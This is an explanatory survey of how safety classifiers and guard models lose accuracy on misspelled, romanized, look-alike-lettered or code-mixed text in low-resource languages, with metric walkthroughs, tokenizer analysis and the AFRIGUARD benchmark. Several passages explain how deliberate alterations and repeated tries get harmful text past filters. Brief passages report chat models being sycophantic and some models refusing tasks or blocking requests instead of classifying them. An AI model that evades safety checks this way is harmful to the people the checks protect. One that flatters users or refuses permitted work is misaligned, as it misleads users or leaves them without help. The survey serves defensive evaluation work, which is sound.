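# How well safety classifiers withstand altered text in low-resource languages

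## Safety classifiers, low-resource languages and altered text

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and companies that offer chat models run them on users' messages and the chat model's replies. Developers build and test them mostly on text in standard spelling, in English and a few other languages with plenty of data. But people often mistype, leave off accents, use Latin letters for a language that has its own script, or change language mid-sentence. They can also do any of this deliberately to get past a filter. Researchers want to know how much worse the classifiers perform on such text, and whether the loss is greater in languages with little data than in English.

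### What a safety classifier takes in and puts out

The longest-established kind of safety classifier rates posts. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service takes in a sentence or short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for *toxicity*, roughly meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. To use the score, somebody has to pick a threshold, say 0.7, and treat everything above it as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent comments. The score alone doesn't show where to set the threshold, since 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Perspective covers 18 languages, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last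 day.

Toxicity is a broader concept than *hate speech*, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A classifier built for one may not measure the other well, but Hartmann and colleagues find that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable.

A guard model screens the messages to and from a chat model. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a typical one in *PolyGuard*. It takes a user's prompt and, optionally, the chat model's answer. It labels each as harmful or safe, identifies the categories of harm involved, and indicates whether the answer is a refusal. The operator then decides how to handle the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists the options as allow, block, log, route or escalate.

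Some guard models, such as the one described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Even with unaltered text, switching from loose to strict mode lowers the largest version's F1 (an accuracy score explained below) from 82.8 to 68.9 on one set of English prompts and raises it from 76.0 to 91.4 on another.

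A general chat model can also classify prompts instead of a special-purpose model. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) provides a template that includes the policy and the prompt and instructs the model to return only "Safe" or "Unsafe". The model's label can differ from its own behavior, because it can label a request safe and then decline to help with it. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately by having six chat models first classify a set of prompts and then respond to the harmful ones.

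### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, or little labelled data, to train a model on. The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource. Bangla, also known as Bengali, has about 250 million speakers, but researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Too Late to Train, Too Early To Use?* (2024) calls it low-resource, while *Lost in Translation* (2023) puts it in a medium-resource group with Hindi and Indonesian.

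*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) places it in class 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale counts labelled datasets in two large catalogues and uses Wikipedia pages to estimate how much raw text exists. The paper opens by comparing two official languages. One has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

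Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the available text, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences. The scores only partly track speaker numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their speaker numbers would predict because institutions and volunteers have worked on them. Malay scores only 24, largely because researchers file the data it shares with Indonesian under Indonesian.

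Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for calling a language low-resource. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found definitions based on political standing, the supply of speakers and experts, data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at about 40%. Other researchers set numerical bands. For example, *DCAD-2000* (2025) borrows a rule that classifies a language as low-resource if it has 100,000 to 1 million items of data, very low-resource if it has fewer, and high-resource if it has more than 100 million. Massoud and Ahmadi counted 1,073 languages that at least one paper had called low-resource or something similar.

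Polish, Korean and Russian are not low-resource languages under any sensible definition. Joshi and colleagues put Korean and Russian in class 4, one step below English, and all three are among the 17 "major languages" that PolyGuard covers. Korean is also the third-largest language in Qwen3Guard's training data. A test in Korean is useful evidence about text outside English, but it cannot replace a test in a low-resource language such as Amharic.

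Safety classifiers often lack labelled examples of harm, and a long list of supported languages can hide the shortage. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up 48.5% of its training data, and all languages outside the 13 best-represented together account for 5.6%.

*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) quotes an older definition, from a survey by Besacier and colleagues, that includes the lack of a single writing system or stable spelling among the signs of a low-resource language. When a language has no stable spelling, researchers partly decide what counts as "clean" text, and some text that looks altered is just how people write.

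### The ways text changes

A perturbation is a change to the text that keeps its meaning for a human reader. The kinds below recur in the research.

| Perturbation | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The train leaves at noon | The trian leaves at noon |
| Dropped diacritics | teşekkürler (Turkish, "thanks") | tesekkurler |
| Look-alike characters | apple | аpple, with a Cyrillic first letter |
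| Spacing | good morning | g o o d m o r n i n g |
| Romanization | ধন্যবাদ (Bangla, "thank you") | dhonnobad |
| Code-mixing | আমি কাল বাজারে যাব ("I will go to the market tomorrow") | আমি কাল market-এ যাব |
| Word substitution | The film was funny | The movie was amusing |
| Paraphrase | The meeting starts at nine | We begin our meeting at nine o'clock |

Typos come in four forms: a wrong letter, an extra letter, a missing letter, or two letters in the wrong order. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generate all four from each language's keyboard layout, so that a wrong letter is usually next to the right one on the keyboard. Bengali speakers judged about 9 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 6 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard. Bengali also has types of error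 that an English typo generator would never produce. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) lists mishandled conjuncts, which are clusters of consonants that the script joins into one shape, and letters swapped for others that sound alike.

The changes in the first few rows of the table leave the words intact for a reader but can change a great deal for a model, because a subword tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, may break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. Word substitution and paraphrase can change the meaning so much that the sentence is no longer harmful. A classifier that lets such a sentence through has made no mistake, so someone who speaks the language has to check the altered text. For a similar reason, native speakers wrote the altered versions in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) by hand, which kept the benchmark to a small set built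 on 40 everyday questions.

Nearly every alteration in the table can be innocent or an attempt to evade detection. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) trace the habit of dropping diacritics to old software and hardware that could handle only basic Latin characters, whereas look-alike letters are a common trick for confusing spam filters. Many Bangla speakers routinely romanize their writing, but Kabir and colleagues found that romanization also gets harmful prompts past classifiers that catch them in Bangla script. The writer's intent cannot be determined from the text alone.

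An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the text that somebody chose because it makes the classifier err, perhaps after trying dozens of others. Its success rate therefore describes something near the worst case. Random noise and ordinary variation describe typical use, so results from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

The other reason is that an operator who treats Latin-letter Bangla as a sign of evasion will catch more evaders but also block many people who are writing to their friends. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the related point that if a script or language appears mainly in the harmful training examples, a model can learn to treat the script itself as a warning sign.

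### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a classifier checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, and then checks the same posts after someone has altered every one. This is a *paired comparison*. Only the written form differs, so any change in the results comes from the alteration.

| | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 48 |
| Harmful, passed as safe | 20 | 52 |
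| Harmless, flagged | 45 | 54 |
| Harmless, passed as safe | 855 | 846 |
| **Miss rate** | 20% | 52% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 5% | 6% |
| **Accuracy** | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| **Macro-F1** | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as safe, which here rises from 20 of 100 to 52 of 100. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, which rises from 45 of 900 to 54 of 900. Accuracy reflects little of this change, falling by only about four points while the misses more than double, because 900 of the 1,000 items are harmless. For the same reason, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

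*Macro-F1* is an attempt to repair this. For the harmful class on clean text, precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful (80 of 125, or 0.64) and recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 0.80). F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.71. The same sum for the harmless class gives 0.96, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.84. The classifier that never flags anything drops to 0.47.

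A weakness of macro-F1 is that it depends on the mix of test items and the number of classes. About two thirds of the test prompts in BanglaShield are unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic, so a macro-F1 from that benchmark would not apply to a live service even if the classifier performed identically on each type of prompt. Kabir and colleagues use four levels of severity, which is a harder task than a yes-or-no decision, and they compare the guard models, which answer only safe or unsafe, on miss rate alone.

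The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified items whose label an attack manages to change. If the 20 harmful posts that the classifier missed at first stay missed, the alteration has flipped 32 of the 80 that the classifier originally caught, a success rate of 40%. If the nine new false alarms also count as flips, and the denominator is all 935 posts that the classifier originally got right, the rate is 41 of 935, or 4.4%. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that tries fifty versions of each post and keeps whichever works will look stronger than a single random typo against the same classifier.

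### The extra drop

A low score on altered Bangla text can mean that the classifier was already bad at Bangla, that the alteration hurt it, or both. We can't tell from that score whether the alteration does more harm in Bangla than in English. To measure that, we need the *extra drop*, which is the fall in score under an alteration in the low-resource language minus the fall under the same alteration in English. Calculating it takes four scores, one clean and one altered in each language. The invented scores below are percentages of harmful items that the classifier catches.

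| | Clean | Altered | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Low-resource language | 50 | 36 | 14 | 28% |

The extra drop in the low-resource language is 14 − 18 = −4 points, so the loss is larger in English. As a share of the clean score, however, the extra drop is 28% − 20% = 8 percentage points, so the loss is larger in the low-resource language. Both calculations are correct, and researchers use both. Altıntaş and colleagues divide each loss by the clean score, while Kabir and colleagues report losses in points.

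Relative losses also depend on whether one counts catches or misses. In the same data, misses in English rise from 10 to 28, nearly tripling, while misses in the low-resource language rise from 50 to 64, an increase of 28%. Counted this way, English looks much worse in relative terms as well as in points. The losses in points are 18 and 14 under either count, which is an argument for using points. However, a small drop in points can simply reflect a low starting score, since a classifier that catches very little has very little left to lose. The safest course is to report all four scores so that readers can calculate both kinds of loss.

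It is also hard to apply "the same perturbation" to two languages. Zhao and colleagues set the number of typos in proportion to the number of words, but one Turkish word can express what takes three or four words in English, so an equal rate may not do equal damage. For romanization, there is no English loss to subtract, because English is already written in Latin letters. A researcher has to choose a substitute for the English side of the comparison or report only the loss in the other language and leave the comparison unresolved.

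## Why altered text defeats classifiers that do well on clean text

Changing two letters in a 60-letter post can produce about 1.1 million different versions (1,770 pairs of positions, times 25 × 25 wrong letters for each pair). A classifier may handle nearly all of them and still fail on a few thousand. Accidental typos are unlikely to produce one of those, but someone who wants to evade the filter can keep trying versions until one gets through.

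### Average-case and worst-case error

Let x be an item, y its correct label, h the classifier, and G the set of permitted perturbations. Each perturbation g in G turns x into g(x). Then

average-case error = E[ P( h(g(x)) ≠ y ) ], with g drawn at random from G,

worst-case error = E[ max over all g in G of 1{ h(g(x)) ≠ y } ],

where E is the average over items, and 1{ } equals 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a post has 20 permitted versions and the classifier misses two of them. That post counts as 0.1 of an error in the average case and as a whole error in the worst case. Worst-case error is therefore never the smaller of the two, and adding alterations to G can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

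Worst-case robustness assumes an adversary who searches every permitted alteration. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes this adversary and a "lazy" one who only picks a probability distribution over the alterations. With a million versions of each post, researchers can't search them all, so the attack success rates they report are a lower bound on what a perfect search would find.

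The gap between errors on random changes and errors on deliberately chosen ones is well known from image classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that leading classifiers coped fairly well with random noise but failed on noise chosen to fool them, and it analyzes noise that is partly random and partly chosen. Text is altered in this mixed way when someone makes 20 versions of a post with random typos and publishes one that gets past the classifier.

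Even a few tries make a big difference. If each version evades the classifier with probability 0.1, and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ = 0.88.

Independence is a strong assumption because versions of the same post share most of their words, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Some posts are also easier to disguise than others. The invented cases below all have an average-case error of 10%.

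| Versions tried per post | Every version of every post evades with chance 10%, independently | Half the posts evade with chance 20% per version, the other half never | One post in ten always evades, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

A test with one random typo per post gives the same result in all three columns, although a persistent person gets almost every post past the classifier in the first column and only a tenth in the last. Likewise, a classifier's performance can drop equally in two languages under random typos even if one language is far easier to attack, so finding no extra drop under random noise does not rule out a large one under deliberate attack.

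The calculation also treats each try as independent of the others. A person who can see the classifier's score can keep the changes that lower it and build on them, which may work much faster than 20 blind guesses. Anyone who sees no response at all has to guess which version worked.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes a standard between average-case and worst-case performance, under which a model has to be right on most perturbations of an item rather than all of them. The experiments use small image datasets, but the idea carries over to text. An operator might accept a classifier that is right on 95% of the misspelled versions of a post. Such a standard calls for caution, because a classifier that is right on 90% of versions can still let through 88% of posts if the poster tries 20 versions of each.

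### What a typo does to the tokens

A small change to a text can make a classifier err partly because of how the text reaches the model. A subword tokenizer builds its vocabulary from a large sample of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings stay split into several. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and works from those numbers rather than from the letters.

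Altıntaş and colleagues show how various tokenizers split the English word "doctor" and the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days"), with and without an error. The tokenizers come from mBERT, an older multilingual model; Meta's Llama-3.2; GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose vocabulary comes only from English text; and ByT5, which reads raw bytes.

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro | gün sayısı | güns ayısı |
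|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro | gün + sayısı | gün + s + ay + ısı |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro | gün + sayısı | gü + ns + ay + ısı |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct + ro | g + ü + n + say + ı + s + ı | g + ü + ns + ay + ı + s + ı |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o | single bytes | single bytes |

The English typo replaces a token that appeared in many sentences about doctors in the model's training data with fragments that appeared mostly inside other words. Moving one space in the Turkish phrase has a similar effect with the mBERT and Llama-3.2 tokenizers, and one of the resulting fragments is "ay", which is Turkish for "month".

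GPT-2's tokenizer has so little Turkish in its vocabulary that it splits the correctly spelled phrase into seven pieces. The misspelled phrase also becomes seven pieces, five of them unchanged. Thin coverage makes it harder for the model to learn what the clean phrase means, but it also leaves no whole word for the misspelling to break. Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise. If so, a classifier could score low on clean text in a poorly covered language but lose fairly little accuracy when the text is altered.

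Some misspellings improve how a tokenizer splits a word. BLOOM's and Gemma-2's tokenizers split the correct Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") into sa + atte + ki, but they split the misspelling "saatdeki" into saat + de + ki, which are the word's real parts. A misspelling can also cause errors without breaking a word into pieces. "Week" and "weak" each have their own token, yet changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led 6 of 14 models to a wrong answer.

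Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a typo that is common enough in the tokenizer's training sample, such as "teh", can become a token in its own right. The web contains far more English typos than Amharic ones, so a model has had much more chance to learn that "teh" means "the" than to learn what a common Amharic typo means.

### Tokens per word

The usual measure of fragmentation is *fertility*, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. For "gün sayısı", mBERT's fertility is 1, and the misplaced space raises it to 2. GPT-2's fertility is 3.5 with or without the misplaced space.

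Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured fertility on professionally translated sentences in 19 African languages and set it beside GPT-4o's average accuracy on three published tests. A selection:

| Language | Tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | not compared |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 69% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 37% |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 64% |
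| Amharic | 8.97 | 59% |

Amharic's fertility is 7.36 times that of English with GPT-5's tokenizer but only 2.47 times with Gemma 4's, whose larger vocabulary includes more of the Ethiopic script. High fertility therefore depends on both the language and the tokenizer, and the tokenizer's designers can change it. Adding more training text in the language doesn't always lower it. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports an experiment in which raising the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's training text barely changed fertility. The obstacle was an earlier step that splits text into rough words before vocabulary training, because it did not count Nepali vowel signs as letters.

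Gubler (2026) found in *Tokka-Bench* that GPT-2 needs about 7.5 tokens for a Hindi word, but warns that fertility (tokens per word) is reliable mainly for comparing tokenizers within one language, because a "word" is a different unit in different languages. Somide treats the ratio of a language's fertility to English's as the number of extra tokens needed for the same meaning. This overstates the extra tokens for Amharic, which puts into one word what English often spreads over several.

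Fertility, the average number of pieces per word, can also hide heavy splitting of a single word. A ten-word sentence has a fertility of 2 if every word is split into two pieces, but also if nine words stay whole and one is split into eleven. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) criticizes the measure for this. The difference could be crucial for a safety classifier, because the heavily split word may be the one that makes the sentence harmful.

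The evidence that fertility predicts which languages a classifier handles badly is mixed. Across the 15 languages that had both measurements, Somide found essentially no correlation between fertility relative to English and GPT-4o's accuracy (r = 0.04). Accuracy is low in Wolof despite its low fertility, probably because there is so little Wolof text to train on, and moderately good in Amharic even though the tokenizer splits its words into many fragments. With only 15 languages, a modest relationship could easily go unnoticed.

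*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a different behavior. Shah and colleagues tested six chat models in 38 languages for sycophancy, meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user, even when the user's view is false or harmful. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with fertility. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which cover Indian languages better, did not follow that pattern. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they didn't swap the tokenizer in any model and retrain it. The languages that a tokenizer splits most usually also have the least training data, so either the splitting or the lack of data could explain the result.

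*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to separate the effects of thin training data and high fertility (many tokens per word). It finds that the internal activity associated with a chat model's usual assistant persona is weaker in high-fertility languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, still predicted this weakness after controlling for fertility. Thin data therefore seems to matter separately from fertility, at least for this measure.

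Experiments that train models with different tokenizers offer stronger evidence. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews several and reports that fertility did not always predict model performance, and that a tokenizer designed to use as few tokens as possible did not produce better models. It also cites a finding that for encoder models, the type behind many hate-speech classifiers, a tokenizer made for one language can matter about as much as the amount of training data. These results suggest that a good tokenizer can help, but that fertility alone is a poor way to identify one.

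### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

TokSuite is the most direct test of how tokenizers affect how much performance models lose on altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. All had the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text: 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in clean and altered form, with about 5,000 items in all.

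Noise in this benchmark includes typos, keyboard slips, scanning errors and missing spaces. The models lost on average 0.15 of their clean accuracy on noisy text in English and 0.21 in the other four languages.

| Models | Noise drop, English | Noise drop, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| With ByT5's tokenizer | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| With BLOOM's tokenizer | 0.18 | 0.18 |
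| With Comma's tokenizer | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Average of 20 public models, trained for much longer | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The extra drop in the other languages is therefore 0.06 as a share of clean accuracy, but only about three percentage points. Clean accuracy averaged 95% in English and about 82% in the other languages, so the losses come to roughly 14 and 17 points respectively.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of tests. The non-English average includes Chinese written in Latin letters with every space removed, which alone caused a drop of 0.53 and has no close equivalent in English. Keyboard slips, which are easier to compare across languages, caused drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. The drops in Turkish and Farsi were therefore larger than in English, while those in Italian and Chinese were about the same.

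Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that fragmentation explains the non-English losses, with words that carry many endings, as in Turkish, affected most. Results for the byte-level model, ByT5, partly support this. Swapping two letters gives ByT5 the same bytes in a slightly different order, and its performance drop under noise outside English was among the smallest of the 14 models. It did this despite training on only 100 GB of text, compared with more than 400 GB for most of the others, because all the models had the same token budget and encoding text as bytes takes more tokens. However, ByT5 also has the highest average fertility (tokens per word) in the study, at 5.79, and fertility had no significant correlation with benchmark performance across all the tokenizers.

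Reading bytes does not guarantee robustness, though. Among the 20 public models in the last row, the byte-level BLT-1B had the largest noise drop outside English, at 0.23. The most robust tokenizer overall was TokenMonster, which has a small, English-only vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that it does well because it splits the same word the same way regardless of capitals or spacing. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 14, 76% against an average of 84%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from its lower starting accuracy.

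Differences between individual tokenizers can also be partly due to chance. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the Llama model from two other random starting points, its non-English noise drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.29. The averages over 14 models are more dependable.

The public models give the most worrying result for low-resource languages. They were trained on far more text than the controlled models, and noise lowers their performance in English less than half as much. In other languages, though, their drop is only about a quarter smaller, so the extra drop relative to English grows from 0.06 to 0.10. Longer training may mostly add exposure to English misspellings, but the public models also differ from the 14 controlled models in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

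None of TokSuite's four non-English languages is low-resource in its training data, since each made up 15% of the tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are much larger than in massively multilingual models and that their results may therefore understate the problem. The models also answer general-knowledge questions rather than judge harm, whereas a safety classifier has a threshold that can increase or reduce the loss caused by altered text.

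### How a threshold changes the loss

The following example is illustrative, and real scores are never this neat. Suppose a classifier gives safe text scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Unsafe English text follows N(3,1). The operator flags everything above 1.645, which produces false alarms on 5% of safe text. The share of unsafe text that the classifier catches is

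detection = Φ(m − 1.645),

where m is the mean score of unsafe text and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For English this is Φ(1.355), or 91%.

Now suppose misspellings lower every unsafe score by 1. English detection falls to Φ(0.355), or 64%. In a language with less training data, unsafe text may score lower even before it is misspelled, with scores distributed as, say, N(2,1) or N(1,1). The misspellings lower those scores by 1 too.

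| Unsafe text, clean | Caught, clean | Caught, altered | Points lost | Share of clean detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1), English | 91% | 64% | 27 | 30% |
| N(2,1) | 64% | 26% | 38 | 59% |
| N(1,1) | 26% | 5% | 21 | 81% |

The alteration changes the scores in the same way in every row, yet the extra drop is 11 points in the second row and minus 6 in the third. The loss is greatest when most unsafe scores start just above the threshold and the alteration pushes them just below it. English loses less because its unsafe scores start further above the threshold. In the last row, the classifier already missed three quarters of unsafe text, so it had few detections to lose. After the alteration, it flags 5% of unsafe text, which is no higher than the rate for safe text.

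A positive extra drop in points is therefore weak evidence that an alteration disrupts the model more in one language than in another. It may only mean that the classifier was less confident in that language before the text was altered. If researchers publish the scores as well as the final labels, readers can check whether the alteration shifts the scores more in that language.

The operator could lower the threshold for the weaker language. Under N(2,1), a threshold of 0.645 catches 91% of clean unsafe text but flags 26% of safe text instead of 5%. Someone has to weigh missed unsafe text against wrongly flagged safe text for each language, which doesn't happen when a service applies a threshold tuned on English to, say, mixed Tamil and English.

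The example also assumes that altering safe text doesn't change its scores. If unusual spelling raised those scores by 0.5, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 13%. A classifier that had learned to treat unusual spelling as a sign of harm would raise the scores of safe text in this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that classifiers can learn to treat scripts as such a sign.

### Other possible causes

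Fragmented tokens are one reason scores might shift. Three others are often given: the model relies on a few telltale words, its training data is clean, and it has never seen the altered spellings. Of these three, only unfamiliar spellings have some experimental support here, and that evidence comes from language models rather than safety classifiers.

A toy classifier that adds up a weight for each word shows the risk of relying on telltale words. Suppose it flags messages about football when the total is above 1.645. In a six-word message, "goalkeeper" has a weight of 2.5 and the other five words have 0.1 each, for a total of 3.0. If the writer misspells "goalkeeper" and the classifier no longer recognizes it, the total drops to 0.5 and the message is not flagged. If each of the six words had a weight of 0.5 instead, the same misspelling would lower the total from 3.0 to only 2.5, and the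 classifier would still flag the message.

A classifier's reliance on a few words could explain much of the gap between its average-case and worst-case error. If its decision on a six-word post depends on "goalkeeper", a typo in a randomly chosen word would hit that word one time in six, while a person who knew which word mattered would hit it every time. Low-resource languages might be more exposed, because a classifier with few labelled examples may learn only the most obvious words for each kind of harm. This explanation for losses in low-resource languages is conjecture. Researchers could test it by misspelling the highest-weighted word in some posts and an equally long, low-weighted word in others, in both English and the low-resource language, and comparing the losses.

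Classifiers for low-resource languages may fail on altered text because their training data is too tidy. A developer who lacks labelled examples of harmful posts in, say, Khmer can translate English ones by machine. Translation software generally produces standard spelling in the native script, in one language at a time, so the training data would contain few of the typos, dropped accents and sentences mixing languages that people write. This explanation is conjecture. A developer could test it by training one classifier on translated posts and another on the same number of posts by native speakers, then comparing how much accuracy each loses when the text is altered.

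Translated test data can also hide the problem. Shah and colleagues used machine translation to produce their prompts and had two fluent speakers per language check them. This guards against mistranslation, but it doesn't make the prompts look like casual typing. If the training and test sets both come from translation software, a developer can learn little from a high score on clean text about how the classifier handles ordinary messages.

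The evidence for unseen spellings as a cause is stronger. Farsi writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels, although including them is correct. Adding these marks reduced the accuracy of TokSuite's models by an average of 41% relative to clean text, about four times the 10% reduction from putting the wrong accents on Italian words. Writing Farsi in Latin letters reduced accuracy by 55%, and typing it on an Arabic keyboard, which lacks some Farsi letters, reduced it by 43%. Typing Turkish on an English keyboard reduced it by 16%.

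Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the losses from added marks to tokenizers trained on little text containing them. The tokenizer clearly plays a part, since the Farsi loss ranged from 0.21 with TokenMonster's tokenizer to 0.60 with Llama-3.2's among models trained on the same mix of text. But that mix presumably contained few vowel marks, so the models had little chance to learn them under any tokenizer. Retraining the same models with marked Farsi added would show how much of the loss comes from lack of exposure. Retraining might not fully solve the safety problem, because some chat models can decode altered text and still fail to act on its meaning.

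## Benchmarks of guard models on unaltered text in low-resource languages

A guard model's drop in score on altered text is hard to interpret without its score on unaltered text, which few researchers had measured in African languages until recently. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide scores on unaltered text in 14 of these languages, counting Twi as a form of Akan.

### A thousand prompts in each of ten languages

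*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents the larger benchmark, which covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with 982 to 1,000 test prompts in each language.

For each language, the chat model Grok 3 wrote about 500 short scenarios in English, each set in a country where people speak that language. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 because other models lacked information about current local conditions or refused to write about sensitive topics. Grok 3 wrote two harmless prompts and two harmful ones for each scenario. A scenario about swindlers posing as aid agencies in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, led to a harmless question about how to register a charity there and a harmful request for a fake fundraising email. The two prompts share a topic, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic alone.

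Google Translate translated the prompts into the ten languages, and native speakers corrected the results. Three native speakers also labelled each prompt safe or unsafe, and on average all three agreed on 98.8% of them. That figure is somewhat inflated because annotators in languages with low agreement had to review their labels first. Agreement was also high because the prompts are clear-cut. Grok 3 was instructed to write either "benign" requests or "highly dangerous or illegal" ones, while real traffic has far more borderline cases.

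Every prompt exists in English too, which makes this a paired comparison in which only the language differs.

### Scores close to guessing

Azime and colleagues tested guard models from the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard, WildGuard and DynaGuard families. Nearly half of the guards had an average F1 of 53.1% or less across the ten languages. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 53.1%, and its 27-billion-parameter version scored lower.

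The metric is *weighted F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by class size. About half of the prompts are harmful, so weighted F1 nearly equals macro-F1. Some invented classifiers illustrate what a score means on a balanced test set.

| Invented classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Weighted F1 | F1 for the harmful class alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
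| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Flags too much | 90% | 70% | 56% | 69% |
| Misses too much | 30% | 10% | 56% | 43% |

A score of 53.1% is barely better than chance. The last two classifiers have the same weighted F1 but would behave very differently on altered text. The one that flags too much catches 90% of harmful prompts, so misspellings could lower its detection rate by up to 90 percentage points. The one that misses too much catches only 30%, so its rate can fall by at most 30 points, and a researcher who looked only at the size of the drop might call it more robust.

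Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm in the African languages, while the other guards tended to flag harmless prompts. A test of misspelled Hausa would need to report miss rates and false-alarm rates separately, because a guard that flags nearly everything in Hausa will do the same when the Hausa is misspelled.

Language accounts for only part of the low scores. Azime and colleagues gave each model the same five sets of instructions and averaged the results, except that paid models got only one set to save money. Guard models are usually trained on a fixed format with their own list of harms, so unfamiliar instructions may have hurt them more than they hurt general chat models. This would lower their English scores too, so it doesn't explain the gap between English and the African languages as well.

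### The gap to English

The guard models score much lower on the African-language versions of the prompts than on the English ones. The gap is often larger for models that are better at detecting harm in English. General chat models can also have this gap, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores about 15 points lower in the African languages, but commercial chat models mostly do well in both English and the African languages.

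A model can have a small gap between English and the African languages and still score poorly in both. The only open models that did slightly better in the African languages than in English had extra training on African text, notably the 4-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen3.5, which scored just 41.8% in English, worse than random guessing. The 9-billion-parameter version is a much better candidate for tests on altered text. It averaged 90.6% in the African languages, the best result of any open model, so a fall after misspelling would be easy to see.

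Guards did still worse at naming the type of harm. With ten categories to choose from, no dedicated guard averaged above 33% F1 in the African languages, and many were below 10%. The best chat models reached only about 55%, so the task is hard for them too. Categories such as "ethical and moral risk" also overlap with others, and annotators had to pick whichever seemed most prominent.

Chat models used as classifiers can fail in a different way, by blocking the request instead of returning a judgment. Azime and colleagues found this with some of the models they considered for judging other models' answers.

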